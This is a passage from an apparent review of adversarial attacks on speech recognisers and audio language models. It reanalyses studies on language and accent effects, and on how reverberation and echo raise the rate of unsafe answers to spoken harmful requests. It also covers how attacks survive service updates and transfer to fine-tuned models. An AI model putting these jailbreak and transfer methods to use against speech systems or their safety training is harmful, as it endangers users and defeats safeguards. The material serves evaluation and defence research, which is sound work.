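These are total error rates, whereas the 16 to 60 points for English and Italian are increases. An attacked WER of exactly 100% for Armenian would be an increase of more than 60 points only if the clean WER was below 40%. Olivier and Raj plot the clean error rates but do not list them.

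Their universal perturbation allows a clearer comparison between languages, because they report its effect on every language as an increase, ranging from 20 to 40 points. Armenian and Lithuanian may still have been near the top of that range, but they no longer stand out from the other languages. This perturbation was 5 dB louder than the individual ones and was always aimed at Serbian.

The ranking might also change with the choice of false language, since Serbian did the most damage for most languages but not for Danish or Indonesian. Olivier and Raj suggest studying whether it matters how closely the true and false languages are related.

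### Emotion recognition in German, Italian and English

Emotion recognisers only have to choose a label such as "joy", so attacks on them avoid the complications of spelling and tokenisation. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024) trained the same kind of neural network on three sets of acted speech: EmoDB (ten German actors), EMOVO (six Italian actors) and RAVDESS (24 North American actors).

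They ran five white-box attacks and two black-box ones. PixelAttack changes only a few points of the spectrogram, the picture of sound frequencies over time that the network receives. BoundaryAttack starts from a heavily altered example and shrinks the change as long as the network still gives a wrong answer. The table shows the share of recordings that the networks labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Clean | Average of five white-box attacks | PixelAttack | BoundaryAttack |
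|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoDB, German | 90.9% | 6.4% | 54.7% | 4.5% |
| EMOVO, Italian | 87.2% | 6.8% | 36.4% | 7.6% |
| RAVDESS, English | 91.1% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 20.4% |

The white-box averages are almost identical, and Facchinetti and colleagues conclude that the three languages are about equally vulnerable. But the attacks were so strong that they left little room for a difference to show. They pushed accuracy far below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five emotions.

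The black-box attacks allowed larger differences between the languages to show, but English was the most vulnerable language to PixelAttack and the most resistant to BoundaryAttack. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's more tentative suggestion that English is the most susceptible of the three.

For each dataset, Facchinetti and colleagues chose the settings that reduced accuracy most. In the simplest white-box attack, these settings changed the German spectrograms more than five times as much as the English ones on average. Similar accuracy after the attack therefore doesn't mean the attacks were equally hard to carry out.

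The task also varied between languages. The researchers dropped some emotions from each dataset to leave five, but only joy and disgust remained in all three. The German network had to recognise boredom, for instance, while the English one had to recognise surprise.

Facchinetti and colleagues also compared men's and women's voices. White-box attacks reduced accuracy more for men in 9 of 15 comparisons. If sex made no difference and the comparisons were independent, accuracy would fall more for men in at least 9 of the 15 about 30% of the time.

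PixelAttack produced a much larger gap in English, where the network correctly labelled 41.9% of women's recordings but only 22.5% of men's. Without the attack, its accuracy was 91.1% for both. This 19.4-point gap is almost as large as the 22.5-point gap between German and English under the same attack. The mix of speakers in a dataset could therefore affect a comparison between languages, especially when a language has few speakers, such as the three men and three women in the Italian set.

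### Are languages with little training data more vulnerable?

Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's performance is very easy to degrade in low-resource languages, meaning those with little training data. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* suggests less training data as one possible reason why altered audio had more effect in German, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese than in English. This is plausible because a smaller change to the audio should be enough to cause an error when a recogniser already has low confidence in a word. It is difficult to test, however, because such a recogniser also makes more mistakes without any attack.

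Those mistakes can be so frequent that the transcript is useless even without an attack. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested a large Whisper model on 20 clips in each of 58 languages. The character error rate was about 1% for Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but 144% for Somali, 158% for Khmer and 181% for Amharic. An attack that made Whisper output nothing would lower the Amharic rate to 100%, which is an improvement by this measure.

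With only 20 clips per language, a few extreme cases can also dominate an average. If Whisper gets stuck and writes ten times as many wrong characters as the clip's correct transcript contains, that clip alone adds 50 percentage points to the average error rate. An attack that happens to stop or trigger one such failure could appear to have a large effect on the whole language.

Training hours don't reliably predict clean accuracy either. In *ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti tested several recognisers, without adversarial attacks, on about 13,000 Common Voice recordings per language. Of the three languages they chose, English, German and Italian, English has the most training data. The smallest Whisper model they tested did best on English, with a WER of 26% against 30% for German and 37% for Italian, but the largest did worst on English, with 11% against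 6% for the other two.

Katkov and colleagues think that the more regular spelling of German and Italian may help. The English recordings may also be harder, since Common Voice includes English speakers from around the world. Either way, a comparison that assumes English is the easy language could be wrong for a large model.

Languages with similar clean error rates can differ in how vulnerable they are. Ma and colleagues built segments to silence one language but not English. These worked far better on Chinese than on French, although the two languages had nearly equal clean error rates (counted in characters for Chinese and words for French).

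Pizarro and colleagues measured errors against the recogniser's own transcript of the clean audio, which keeps its original mistakes out of the result. But this is a problem for languages that the recogniser handles badly, because changing one wrong word into another counts as a new error even though the transcript is no less accurate.

Attacks that aim for a chosen sentence are easier to compare, because even a poor recogniser will almost never write that sentence by accident. Markert and colleagues' basic attack usually worked with quieter noise in German, the language with less data. In Pizarro and colleagues' tests of LSTM recognisers, Italian had a higher error rate on clean audio than English, and attacks on it worked with noise about 3 dB quieter, averaged over short segments. Both results fit the claim that weaker recognisers are easier to attack.

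A change to the English LSTM suggests the opposite. Adding a language model lowered its clean WER from 5.4% to 4.2%, but the noise needed for the attack was then 2.6 dB quieter, almost as quiet as for Italian. German, Italian and Mandarin have large speech collections and recognisers that work well, so they are also poor substitutes for languages such as Amharic or Khmer. Armenian and Lithuanian are the closest to low-resource languages in these attack experiments, but the strongest evidence for them is a total error rate that includes an unknown number of errors the recogniser would have made without the attack.

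## Harmful spoken requests across languages, accents and reverberation

A harmful spoken request asks a speech language model, in intelligible speech, for something it should refuse, such as a fake news article meant to cause panic. Most adversarial speech attacks instead add a signal that means nothing to a human listener. Researchers test harmful requests by measuring how often a judge, usually another language model, labels the speech model's answers unsafe. Changing the language or the acoustics can raise this rate, and the effect of one can depend on the other.

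### Six languages and five open models

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr started with the 520 harmful English requests in AdvBench. They machine-translated the requests into five other languages and used two synthetic voices per language to read them aloud. They tested five open models (Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM and Ultravox), chosen because these had refused nearly all harmful requests in an earlier benchmark. They used Llama Guard 3, a Meta model, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of answers classified as unsafe, averaged over the five models.

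| Language | Written request | Unaltered audio |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.38% | 2.02% |
| French | 3.53% | 4.79% |
| Spanish | 3.15% | 5.44% |
| German | 3.92% | 12.31% |
| Italian | 4.07% | 6.54% |
| Portuguese | 6.13% | 6.29% |

Switching from text to audio raised the success rate by 8.39 points in German but barely changed it in English or Portuguese. According to the paper's abstract, multilingual audio succeeded 3.1 times as often as text, but that ratio holds only for German, and the ratio over all six languages is 1.6.

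Poor translation is unlikely to explain the German result, because the written and spoken versions used the same translated requests. The synthetic voices could explain part of it if the German ones were harder to understand, since that would affect the models' handling of German audio but not German text. The paper gives word error rates only for altered recordings, so readers cannot check this.

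### How language and reverberation interact

Roh and colleagues then applied five digital effects to every recording, without playing any of them through a loudspeaker. The effects were three kinds of reverberation, an echo and an imitation of whispering. Each kind of reverberation came from a single impulse response, one from guitar equipment, one from an ordinary room and one from a railway setting.

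With the guitar response, the average unsafe rate rose from 2.02% to 17.62% in English and from 12.31% to 41.58% in German. An interaction means that the effect of reverberation differs between the languages:

interaction = (41.58 − 12.31) − (17.62 − 2.02) = 29.27 − 15.60 = 13.67 points

Reverberation raised the rate by 33.98 points in Italian, 18.38 points more than in English. This difference is the interaction, which would be zero if reverberation had added the same number of points in both languages. With English as the source condition, positive interactions like this one are negative generalisation gaps.

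Whether English looks more robust depends on the scale, however, so anyone who draws that conclusion from these results should say which scale they mean. The guitar response multiplied the unsafe rate by 8.7 in English, 6.2 in Italian and 3.4 in German, so English had the largest relative increase. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many extra unsafe answers to expect.

Whether the unsafe rate rises or falls also depends on the kind of reverberation. Each cell of the next table gives the rise in the unsafe rate in percentage points, followed by Whisper's WER in percent on the altered recordings.

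| Language | Guitar equipment | Room | Railway | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.6, 16 | 25.6, 38 | 26.4, 48 | 0.5, 9 |
| French | 26.7, 24 | 27.0, 58 | 21.7, 71 | 11.7, 13 |
| Spanish | 27.2, 19 | 28.4, 38 | 23.2, 80 | 12.9, 5 |
| German | 29.3, 35 | 19.8, 75 | 20.7, 63 | 16.2, 14 |
| Italian | 34.0, 32 | 20.3, 84 | 22.2, 95 | 15.5, 11 |
| Portuguese | 31.8, 28 | 18.8, 95 | 18.9, 71 | 13.6, 12 |

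The room response raised the unsafe rate more in English than in German, Italian or Portuguese, and the railway response raised it more in English than in any other language. The claim that reverberation does less harm in English therefore depends on the guitar response, which least resembles a place where someone would talk to a voice assistant. The guitar response raised the rate more in German than in English for four of the five models, but for MiniCPM it raised the rate by 7.3 points in German and 16.7 in English.

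### Errors in the published figures

The appendix lists most of the average rises for the room, railway and echo effects as if they were final unsafe rates. For the room effect in English, it also subtracts the starting rate twice, which turns a rise of 25.64 points into 23.62. The table above avoids both errors by averaging the rises for the five models.

This section leaves out the effect of whispering because those results look unreliable. Roh and colleagues write that whispering raised Ultravox's unsafe rate in German by 42.21 points, to 47.79%. The same two figures appear for the guitar response, a reverberation effect, in their main results and for whispering in the appendix table. A test of a defence against the guitar response also starts from 47.79%, which suggests that the figure belongs to reverberation.

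Outside English, 9 of the 25 whisper results match a reverberation result for the same model and language to the second decimal. Each result covers about 1,000 recordings, so this many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and a copying error seems more plausible.

When Ultravox is left out of both languages to remove the disputed figure, the guitar response still produces a larger average rise in German (26.0 points) than in English (16.1 points). The difference is 9.9 points instead of 13.7.

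### Weaker refusal or confused answers

Degraded audio could raise the unsafe rate in two ways. The model might understand the request but no longer recognise that it should refuse. Or it might misunderstand the request and give a confused but harmless answer, which the judge then wrongly flags. The measured rate mixes the two:

measured rate = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × a

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge misses 5% of those, with or without reverberation. If confused answers under reverberation raise the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags from 2% to 25%, the measured rate of harmful answers rises from 11.3% to 32.0%, although the model gives no more harmful answers than before.

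The paper includes an example of such a false alarm. Qwen2-Audio received a reverberated Italian request for fake news that could cause panic. It answered with a cheerful announcement of new cards for the card game Hearthstone, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the answer unsafe. Roh and colleagues had chosen this judge partly because they expected it to filter out unrelated answers.

The error rates also suggest that the models were confused. With the railway reverberation, Whisper's word error rate on Italian was 95%, yet the judge flagged 28.7% of the models' answers as unsafe. It's hard to see how a model could comply with a request that was barely intelligible. If reverberation mainly made intelligible requests harder to refuse, the unsafe rate should fall once the audio became unintelligible, unless the judge was flagging something other than compliance.

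Whisper's WER is only a rough guide to what the five models understood, even though they all use parts of some version of Whisper. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) found that Voxtral, another open speech language model, had a transcription score, based on word overlap, of 95% in English and 49% in German, but identified the topic of a recording about equally well in both (73% and 74%).

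The echo results are better evidence of weaker refusal. With an echo, the unsafe rate rose by 16.2 points in German but only 0.5 points in English. Whisper still transcribed the German recordings with a WER of 14%, so most of the request remained intelligible. This difference may be the clearest sign in the study that language and acoustics interact, although it concerns an echo and not reverberation.

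Roh and colleagues also had people check the judge on 50 answers per language from the echo recordings. In German, the judge wrongly flagged 4% and missed 4%. If these are shares of all 50 answers, each is two answers, which is consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 14%. The published check has no results for English or for any of the three kinds of reverberation, where confused answers are more likely.

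"Echo" also covers different conditions. Qwen2-Audio's unsafe rate in German ranged from 17.5% to 40.4% when only the strength of the echo changed. The paper's text, code and appendix give different values for the standard echo.

### Judges that check understanding

Several newer evaluations try to distinguish misunderstanding from unsafe behaviour. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) presents the same unsafe request as text and as audio and checks whether the model understood it before scoring the answer. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), which covers English and Chinese, examines whether a model that responds badly missed a cue in the audio or detected it but failed to act on it.

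Ceccatelli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort answers into refusals, off-topic answers and answers that helped with the harmful request. They argue that a model that misunderstands a request gives an off-topic answer, so misunderstanding can't inflate the count of helpful answers. That depends on GPT-4.1 recognising off-topic answers. Two people checked 180 answers, a quarter of them to single-language requests. They almost never labelled an answer a refusal when GPT-4.1 had labelled it helpful, or the reverse. But in 23 of the 120 comparisons where GPT-4.1's label was "helpful", the human label was "off-topic", which is the same kind of mistake as in the card game example.

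In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge separately whether each answer was safe and whether it was related to the request. Harmless answers to a misunderstood request count as "safe by accident". Only 0.34% of all answers were unrelated to the request but still unsafe or borderline, so misunderstanding probably added little to the unsafe rate in these tests. The tests included background noise but no reverberation.

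The judge was less reliable outside English. It was checked against human labels on 250 answers, using the F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and is 1 at best. For sorting answers into safe, borderline and unsafe, the judge scored 0.89 in English and between 0.73 and 0.79 in the other four languages. F1 does not show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient, so its errors could either widen or narrow a measured difference between languages.

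### Newer models and human voices

RedVox uses recordings of people instead of synthetic voices. Volunteers recorded harmful or stereotyped statements in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German, and added a short written question to each. Savoldi and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial ones (two versions of Gemini 3.1, and GPT-realtime-2). The models gave unsafe answers 5.1% of the time in English and 10.0% of the time in the other languages. Every model had its lowest rate in English except Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate was lower in Spanish.

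The difference between English and the other languages was large mainly in open models. Voxtral gave unsafe answers in 14% of English cases and 24% to 28% of cases in the other languages, while GPT-realtime-2 did so in 0% and 1% to 2%, respectively. GPT-realtime-2's rate was low partly because it misunderstood some requests, which made 8% of its English answers and 16% of its German ones safe only by accident.

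These overall figures mostly reflect written requests, because in about three quarters of RedVox's entries the whole harmful request is in writing and the audio contains only silence or noise. The open models generally gave unsafe or borderline answers more often when the harmful part was spoken.

Both studies tested Qwen2-Audio, so their results for that model are a rough check on the language pattern. The table gives its unsafe rates.

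| Language | Synthetic voices, Roh and colleagues | RedVox |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 5% |
| French | 4.2% | 15% |
| Spanish | 7.4% | 19% |
| German | 9.7% | 13% |
| Italian | 8.9% | 12% |

English had the lowest rate in both studies, and German was about 8 points higher in each. The order of the other languages changed between studies: French had the lowest rate after English in the first but the second highest in the second. The order may reflect the samples as much as the languages, because the released RedVox recordings come from only three French speakers and three Spanish speakers, and the mix of requests differs between languages.

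In SpeechJBB, Ceccatelli and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests in the same five languages on nine models, using clean audio and one synthetic voice. Here too, English usually had the lowest rate of harmful answers. Across all five languages, the rate ranged from 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 46.8% for Voxtral, a much larger gap than those between languages in RedVox.

Several benchmarks show an English advantage, but their rates are not comparable. Gemma 4, an open Google model, gave harmful answers to 24% of the single-language requests in SpeechJBB, but only 5% of its answers in RedVox were unsafe. SpeechJBB counts any on-topic answer that helps with the harmful goal, whereas RedVox has a separate category for borderline answers. Rates also depend on the requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 97% of the single-language requests in SpeechJBB, but an earlier version refused only 53% in the safety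 test of *AHELM* (2025), a general benchmark for audio-language models. That test uses requests designed to get around GPT-4o's safeguards.

Developers publish few safety evaluations in languages other than English. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found that 11 reported a safety evaluation, and three of those 11 covered languages beyond English. Independent benchmarks are becoming broader. *AudioGuard* (2026) introduces one with more than 10,000 labelled audio items in 17 languages and over 50 speaker identities.

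RedVox and SpeechJBB both support the claim that models give fewer unsafe answers in English, but neither tests reverberation, so they cannot confirm or refute the interaction that Roh and colleagues measured.

### Accented English

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* tested accents with 400 English requests. The "natural" accents came from synthetic voices trained on the English spoken in six countries, including Kenya and Australia. The "synthetic" accents came from voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, reading English text.

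Without any effects, the unsafe rate averaged 2.5% for natural accents and 11.4% for synthetic ones. The synthetic accents may simply have been harder to understand, but the researchers published error rates only for the natural ones. With the guitar response, the two rates were almost the same, at 35.4% and 34.7%.

These results make language a less likely explanation for the interaction. With the guitar response, the unsafe rate rose by roughly 29 to 38 points for the six natural English accents, about as much as for German (29) and Italian (34), but by only 15.6 points for American English. Harder recordings cannot fully explain the difference, because Whisper's word error rate was similar for the Philippine accent (19%) and American English (16%). The voices themselves could be responsible, since there was only one for each natural accent and two for American English.

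Human recordings show smaller differences between accents, at least without reverberation. Savoldi and colleagues compared five native and 13 non-native English speakers. Six of the eight models did significantly worse with non-native speakers, but the difference was more than negligible in only three. It was largest for GPT-realtime-2, mainly because it gave non-native speakers more answers that were safe only by accident.

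## What happens to attacks when the target system changes

Three things can change for an attack over time. The operator may update or replace the system. The people speaking to it may sound different, because they have aged, caught a cold or bought a new phone. The attack may also start at a different point in the audio than its designer planned, and a difference of a few milliseconds can matter.

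Researchers have tested the effect of system updates most directly, by sending the same files to commercial services months apart and by trying the same perturbations on related versions of open models. Some conclusions about changed voices and starting times follow from experiments run for other reasons.

### ALIF after three months

Cheng and colleagues retested the digital version of ALIF, their black-box attack on commercial transcription services. On 1 October 2022 they had 50 to 100 working attack files for each of four services. They tested these again on 1 January 2023 and on three later dates that month.

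| Service | 1 October 2022 | 1, 6, 11 and 16 January 2023 | Files that no longer worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% | 100% | None |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 91.53% | 5 of 59 |
| iFLYTEK | 100% | 74.03% | 20 of 77 |
| Tencent | 100% | 94.12% | 3 of 51, 4 of 68 or 5 of 85 |

The paper gives only the percentages. The counts in the last column are the only ones that fit them if each service had 50 to 100 files.

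The October success rate is 100% because the researchers kept only files that worked. In their main experiment on Azure, ALIF found a working file for 9.7 of 12 phrases on average, and a phrase without one could not be retested. The January figures therefore give the share of the files that worked in October that still worked, not the chance that a new attack succeeds.

The way files are selected can also make an attack's success rate appear to decline when the target system hasn't changed. Suppose a service gives slightly different results each time, and each attack file works on 80% of attempts. If researchers keep only the files that pass one test, the success rate for those files starts at 100% and falls to about 80% at the next test.

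The identical January readings make this explanation unlikely. If each of the 77 iFLYTEK files independently had a 74% chance of working on each date, the chance of all four totals being the same would be less than one in a thousand. A steady decline also fits the readings poorly. At the average pace since October, about three more iFLYTEK files would have failed between 1 and 16 January, but the total stayed the same. One or more sudden changes before 1 January fit the figures better.

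An update to the recogniser is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the date and cause are unknown. The paper gives no service versions and reports no tests between October and January. It also has no control recordings of the same commands in ordinary speech, sent on the same dates, which would have shown whether iFLYTEK had become worse at recognising those commands in general. The company could also have changed how it filters audio before recognition without changing the model.

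Cheng and colleagues conclude that ALIF is robust to updates. The Amazon result supports this only if Amazon changed its recogniser in those three months, because otherwise both tests used the same system. The experiment also cannot show that ALIF attacks keep working longer than conventional perturbations, because the researchers did not make any conventional ones on the same day and retest them with the ALIF files.

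Cheng and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect ALIF's files to keep working after a recogniser is retrained. A boundary separates the audio that the recogniser transcribes as a certain command from all other audio. Retraining shifts this boundary, so a file that lay just inside it may end up outside. They argue that conventional searches leave files close to the boundary, while ALIF can leave them farther from it because it alters a speech synthesiser's internal representation of the command. However, ALIF also looks for the most distorted version that the service still recognises, which pushes the file back towards the boundary.

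The loss matters less to an attacker who keeps several files for each command. Cheng and colleagues report that several files per command still worked in January, so an attacker could have switched to one of those, even on iFLYTEK.

Switching to another product from the same company reduced the attacks' success more than the passage of three months did, at least for Microsoft. Of 10 files made for Microsoft's transcription service, 5 worked on its subtitling tool, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from 91.53%. For iFLYTEK, 5 of 11 files worked on the subtitling tool.

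### Devil's Whisper on Siri

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) hid spoken commands in songs and played them to voice assistants. They generated the audio using an open recogniser and a small local model they had trained to imitate the commercial service. Cheng and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that conventional attacks stop working on later versions of a model.

In January 2019, Chen and colleagues tried seven commands on Apple's Siri, using audio files they had made for other companies' systems, and all seven worked. From July 2019, the files no longer worked effectively. Their paper reports such a failure only for Siri.

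The failure may have had little to do with adversarial audio. The researchers also played Siri eight simple mixes, in which an ordinary synthetic voice spoke a command over a song, and only one worked. They suspect that Siri had begun to ignore speech with music in the background, which would make any attack hidden in a song less likely to work, however it was computed. But they had made the mixes for other assistants and report no January results for them on Siri, so the mixes might have failed in January too.

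The paper also doesn't report the number of plays per file on Siri. This matters because even a working file often fails over the air. On Google Assistant, one file succeeded in 4 of 30 plays. At that rate, ten plays would all fail about 24% of the time, even without an update to the system. Chance would be a less likely explanation for seven files failing together, unless all of them had been unreliable from the start.

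One file probably kept working on Google Assistant. Two tables in the paper list a file for the same navigation command with the same SNR, 12.02 dB. It succeeded in 4 of 10 plays in July 2019 and in 18 of 30 in October. The researchers used a different phone in each test, so the higher rate does not mean the attack had become stronger.

Chen and colleagues recorded the software versions of the assistants they attacked, but could not find detailed version numbers for the cloud services. For such services, the test date may be the only clue to which version the researchers attacked.

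### Old attacks in later comparisons

When researchers test an older attack for comparison with their own, a poor result does not necessarily mean that the older attack has weakened with age. CommanderSong, a 2018 attack that hides commands in songs, was designed for the open-source recogniser Kaldi. In July 2019, Chen and colleagues tested its method on eight commands across four assistants, playing each file ten times. None of the 80 plays worked, although ordinary synthetic speech worked every time. The result shows that the method transferred poorly from Kaldi to these assistants, but not whether the attack had weakened since 2018.

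*Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared several older attacks on up to five commercial services. On average, 2 of 20 files worked for an attack built on DeepSpeech, 0.8 for Qin and colleagues' attack on Lingvo, 4.4 for CommanderSong and 11 for Devil's Whisper.

These figures come from several sources, so they are not a clean retest of published samples. Guo and colleagues reran the published code for the attacks on DeepSpeech and Lingvo, obtained some code and samples from the CommanderSong team, and took other figures from earlier papers. They doubled the Devil's Whisper counts, which were out of ten, to match their own format.

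Their table lists 16 successes out of 20 for Devil's Whisper on Microsoft's service, where Chen and colleagues had reported 10 out of 10 in October 2019. The apparent fall from 100% to 80% could come entirely from the counting rule. Chen and colleagues counted a command as successful if at least one of its files worked, while the later figure appears to count individual files.

Guo and colleagues also explain why attacks designed to produce a chosen sentence often fail on a different system. The new recogniser has to recognise every sound in the command as intended, and one error can turn a word into another. If a command has 12 sounds and each independently has a 95% chance of being recognised as intended on the new system, the chance that all of them are is 0.95¹², or 54%. An attack that only has to cause errors can still succeed if it loses some of its effect on individual sounds.

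Guo and colleagues prepared for an unknown recogniser by computing attacks on three open ones together (DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo). This favours changes to the audio that work on more than one model, much as averaging over many simulated rooms favours changes that work in more than one room. In the better version of the attack, an average of 13.7 of 20 files worked on three commercial services. This approach might also help an attack outlast an update, but Guo and colleagues report no later retest of the files.

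### Models with a common ancestor

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser, meaning they train it further on their own recordings. They keep the result private and may assume that this protects it. *TransferBreaker*, by Nafez and colleagues, undermines that assumption because its attack transferred to the private model without querying it, using only the public model.

Four public models were each fine-tuned separately for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, with about 30 hours of speech per language. Average WER across the 12 fine-tuned models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

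The paper also reports the attack's results on the public models, so readers can calculate the generalisation gap. The next table shows the effects and gaps for each public model in percentage points of WER, averaged over the three languages.

| Public model | Effect on the public model | Effect after fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 (XLSR) | 86.8 | 82.1 | 4.7 |
| MMS-1B | 115.1 | 77.1 | 38.0 |
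| Whisper medium | 118.1 | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 125.8 | 67.7 | 58.1 |

The attack lost about a third of its effect on average, but was still strong enough to ruin most transcripts. The loss ranged from almost nothing for Wav2Vec 2.0 to nearly half for Whisper large-v3-turbo. Some of the loss could reflect fewer extra words, since most of the public models had a word error rate well above 100% under attack. But the loss was similar when measured by character error rate, where the average effect fell from 68.5 to 44.0 points.

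More fine-tuning gave the models surprisingly little protection. Nafez and colleagues trained two of them on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech and tested them during training. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the WER under attack fell by 4 to 5 points and remained at about 82%. The clean WER also fell, so the gap between the two shrank by even less.

Shared ancestry offers an explanation. For a small perturbation δ, the rise in a model's error score is roughly

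rise ≈ ‖g‖ × ‖δ‖ × cos θ

where g is the model's gradient and θ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. The attacker chooses δ to suit the public model's gradient. At the start of fine-tuning, the private model is an exact copy, so the perturbation has its full effect. Training then changes the gradient, but if the model stays close to its starting point, much of the alignment can remain.

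Two models that start from different random values have no such connection. A second of audio contains 16,000 numbers, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly at right angles, so cos θ is almost zero. This fits Abdullah and colleagues' finding that attacks almost never transferred between two separately trained copies of the same architecture. The explanation is only rough, because separately trained models can still learn similar features of speech.

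Raina and colleagues likewise found that their muting segments were unlikely to work on Whisper models they had not used to build them. Whisper models of different sizes share a design, but a fine-tuned copy is much more closely related to its parent than a small Whisper model is to a large one. The attacks' goals also differed, since muting requires one particular token to come first, while the attack on fine-tuned models could succeed by causing any error. Testing a muting segment on fine-tuned copies of its own Whisper model would help separate the effect of how closely the models are related from the effect of the attack's goal.

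Successive releases of an open model can share weaknesses too. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that attacks made for DeepSpeech 0.1.0 carried over well to versions 0.2.0 and 0.3.0. They attribute this to similar structures and training methods, but give no success rates.

An update to a commercial service might therefore leave many attacks working if the company trained the old model further, but stop most of them if it trained a replacement from scratch. Companies seldom announce which they have done.

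A developer can also fine-tune a private model to resist attacks computed on the public model it came from. The defence in *TransferBreaker* adds perturbed recordings to the fine-tuning data, with some perturbations computed on the public model alone and others on both models together. It also penalises the private model if its internal representation of a perturbed recording moves too far from the public model's representation of the clean recording.

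With this defence, the average WER under attack was 27.8%, compared with 92.6% for the undefended models. The attack added 8.9 points to the clean WER of 18.9%, whereas it added 76.2 points without the defence. The defence raised WER on clean speech by 2.5 points. With standard adversarial training, which computes perturbations on the private model as it trains, the clean WER was 20.3% and the attack added 22.5 points.

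The 27.8% applies to an attacker who uses only the public model. Nafez and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the defence and uses it to train a substitute model on other data. In six tests on Polish and Portuguese, perturbations from the substitute added about 27 points to the word error rate, while those from the public model added about 8. The defence still helped, but attackers who know about an update can adapt to it.

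### Updates to speech language models

A developer can change a speech language model's audio encoder, its language model, or the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and each change would affect different attacks. An attack like Ziv and colleagues', which pushes the encoder's output towards that of a chosen phrase, depends heavily on the encoder. Whether a harmful request in ordinary speech succeeds depends more on the refusal training, so a developer might block it without changing how the model processes sound.

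Attacks could also carry over between products that reuse the same encoder. A perturbation aimed at the encoder's output would change that output in the same way in each product. Its success would then depend on how each product's language model used the altered output.

To measure the effect of an update, researchers need to send the same audio and written instruction to both versions and score the answers with the same judge. If the judge is a hosted model, its operator may update it too, but researchers can avoid that problem by saving the old answers and scoring them again alongside the new ones. Two safety scores published a year apart, such as Gemini's in AHELM and SpeechJBB, do not measure the effect of an update when the requests differ.

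### Changes in a speaker's voice or recording session

A finished attack on a speaker verifier is a fixed audio file, so ageing in the real speaker's voice does not directly affect it. If the verifier, the stored summary of the enrolled voice and the threshold also stay the same, the file should get the same score in ten years as it does today.

Ageing affects an attack when the operator responds to it. If the verifier starts to reject a genuine customer, the operator may ask them to enrol again, which changes the stored summary of their voice and could make the old attack fail. Lowering the acceptance threshold instead would make the attack easier. Some systems might also update the summary after each accepted login, so a successful attack could shift it towards the attacker's audio.

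The age of the source recordings matters for synthetic voices. An attacker who builds one from ten-year-old interviews imitates a younger version of the speaker, while the bank may have enrolled the speaker's voice last month. An evaluator could measure this effect by testing the same attack against an old and a new enrolment, but would also need to score genuine recordings from both periods.

A speech recogniser stores no enrolled voice, so the effect of a new recording session depends on the type of attack. A perturbation computed for one recording will usually need rebuilding, even if the person repeats the same words. A universal signal should carry over better. Raina and colleagues' muting segments lost at most 6.2 points between English collections, which differed in speakers, rooms and microphones. Two sessions with the same person will usually differ less than those collections did,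 so an ordinary change of session probably makes the segments only slightly less effective. This inference is weaker if the person is very hoarse or whispering, and it does not extend to speaker verifiers.

### Attacks that start at a different moment

A perturbation can also fail because it arrives slightly early or late. If it starts k samples late, the system receives

x(n) + δ(n − k)

instead of x(n) + δ(n), where n is the position in the recording. A perturbation computed for one recording matches particular sounds at particular moments, so a delay of half a second would put most of it over the wrong sounds.

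Much smaller delays can matter for recognisers that cut audio into short frames. If a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds and the attack arrives 5 milliseconds late, each part of the perturbation falls half a frame step from its intended place, and the recogniser calculates different features from it.

Attackers usually make an attack less sensitive to its starting time by averaging over many starting times during the search, as they do with simulated rooms. Protopopov's over-the-air attack included random timing shifts and succeeded less often without them, but he played it too few times to show how much they helped.

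AdvPulse, which Li and colleagues published in 2020, addresses timing more directly. Cheng and colleagues describe its perturbations, each less than a second long, as universal and needing no synchronisation. Such perturbations would suit an attack on live speech, where the attacker cannot know exactly when someone will start talking or what they will say.

The effect of a universal signal may still depend on its position. Raina and colleagues and Ma and colleagues tested muting segments only at the start of recordings. If a segment arrived halfway through a sentence, the model might already have transcribed the first half. An evaluator would then have to count how many of the remaining words the model left out, instead of checking for an empty transcript.

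## Designing an evaluation that can measure the gap

Many of the comparisons so far lack one measurement that would have shown what caused the result. Cheng and colleagues played ALIF's hidden commands at five distances but reported no results for ordinary speech at those distances, and Ma and colleagues tested only one silencing segment on German. Such measurements usually take little extra work if a team plans them before recording.

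### The claim and the attack

The claim "This attack transfers poorly to German" is too vague to test. A testable version is "This segment silences German read speech less often than English read speech on this version of Whisper." It specifies the attack, the outcome, the system and the kind of speech, so the team knows what to record.

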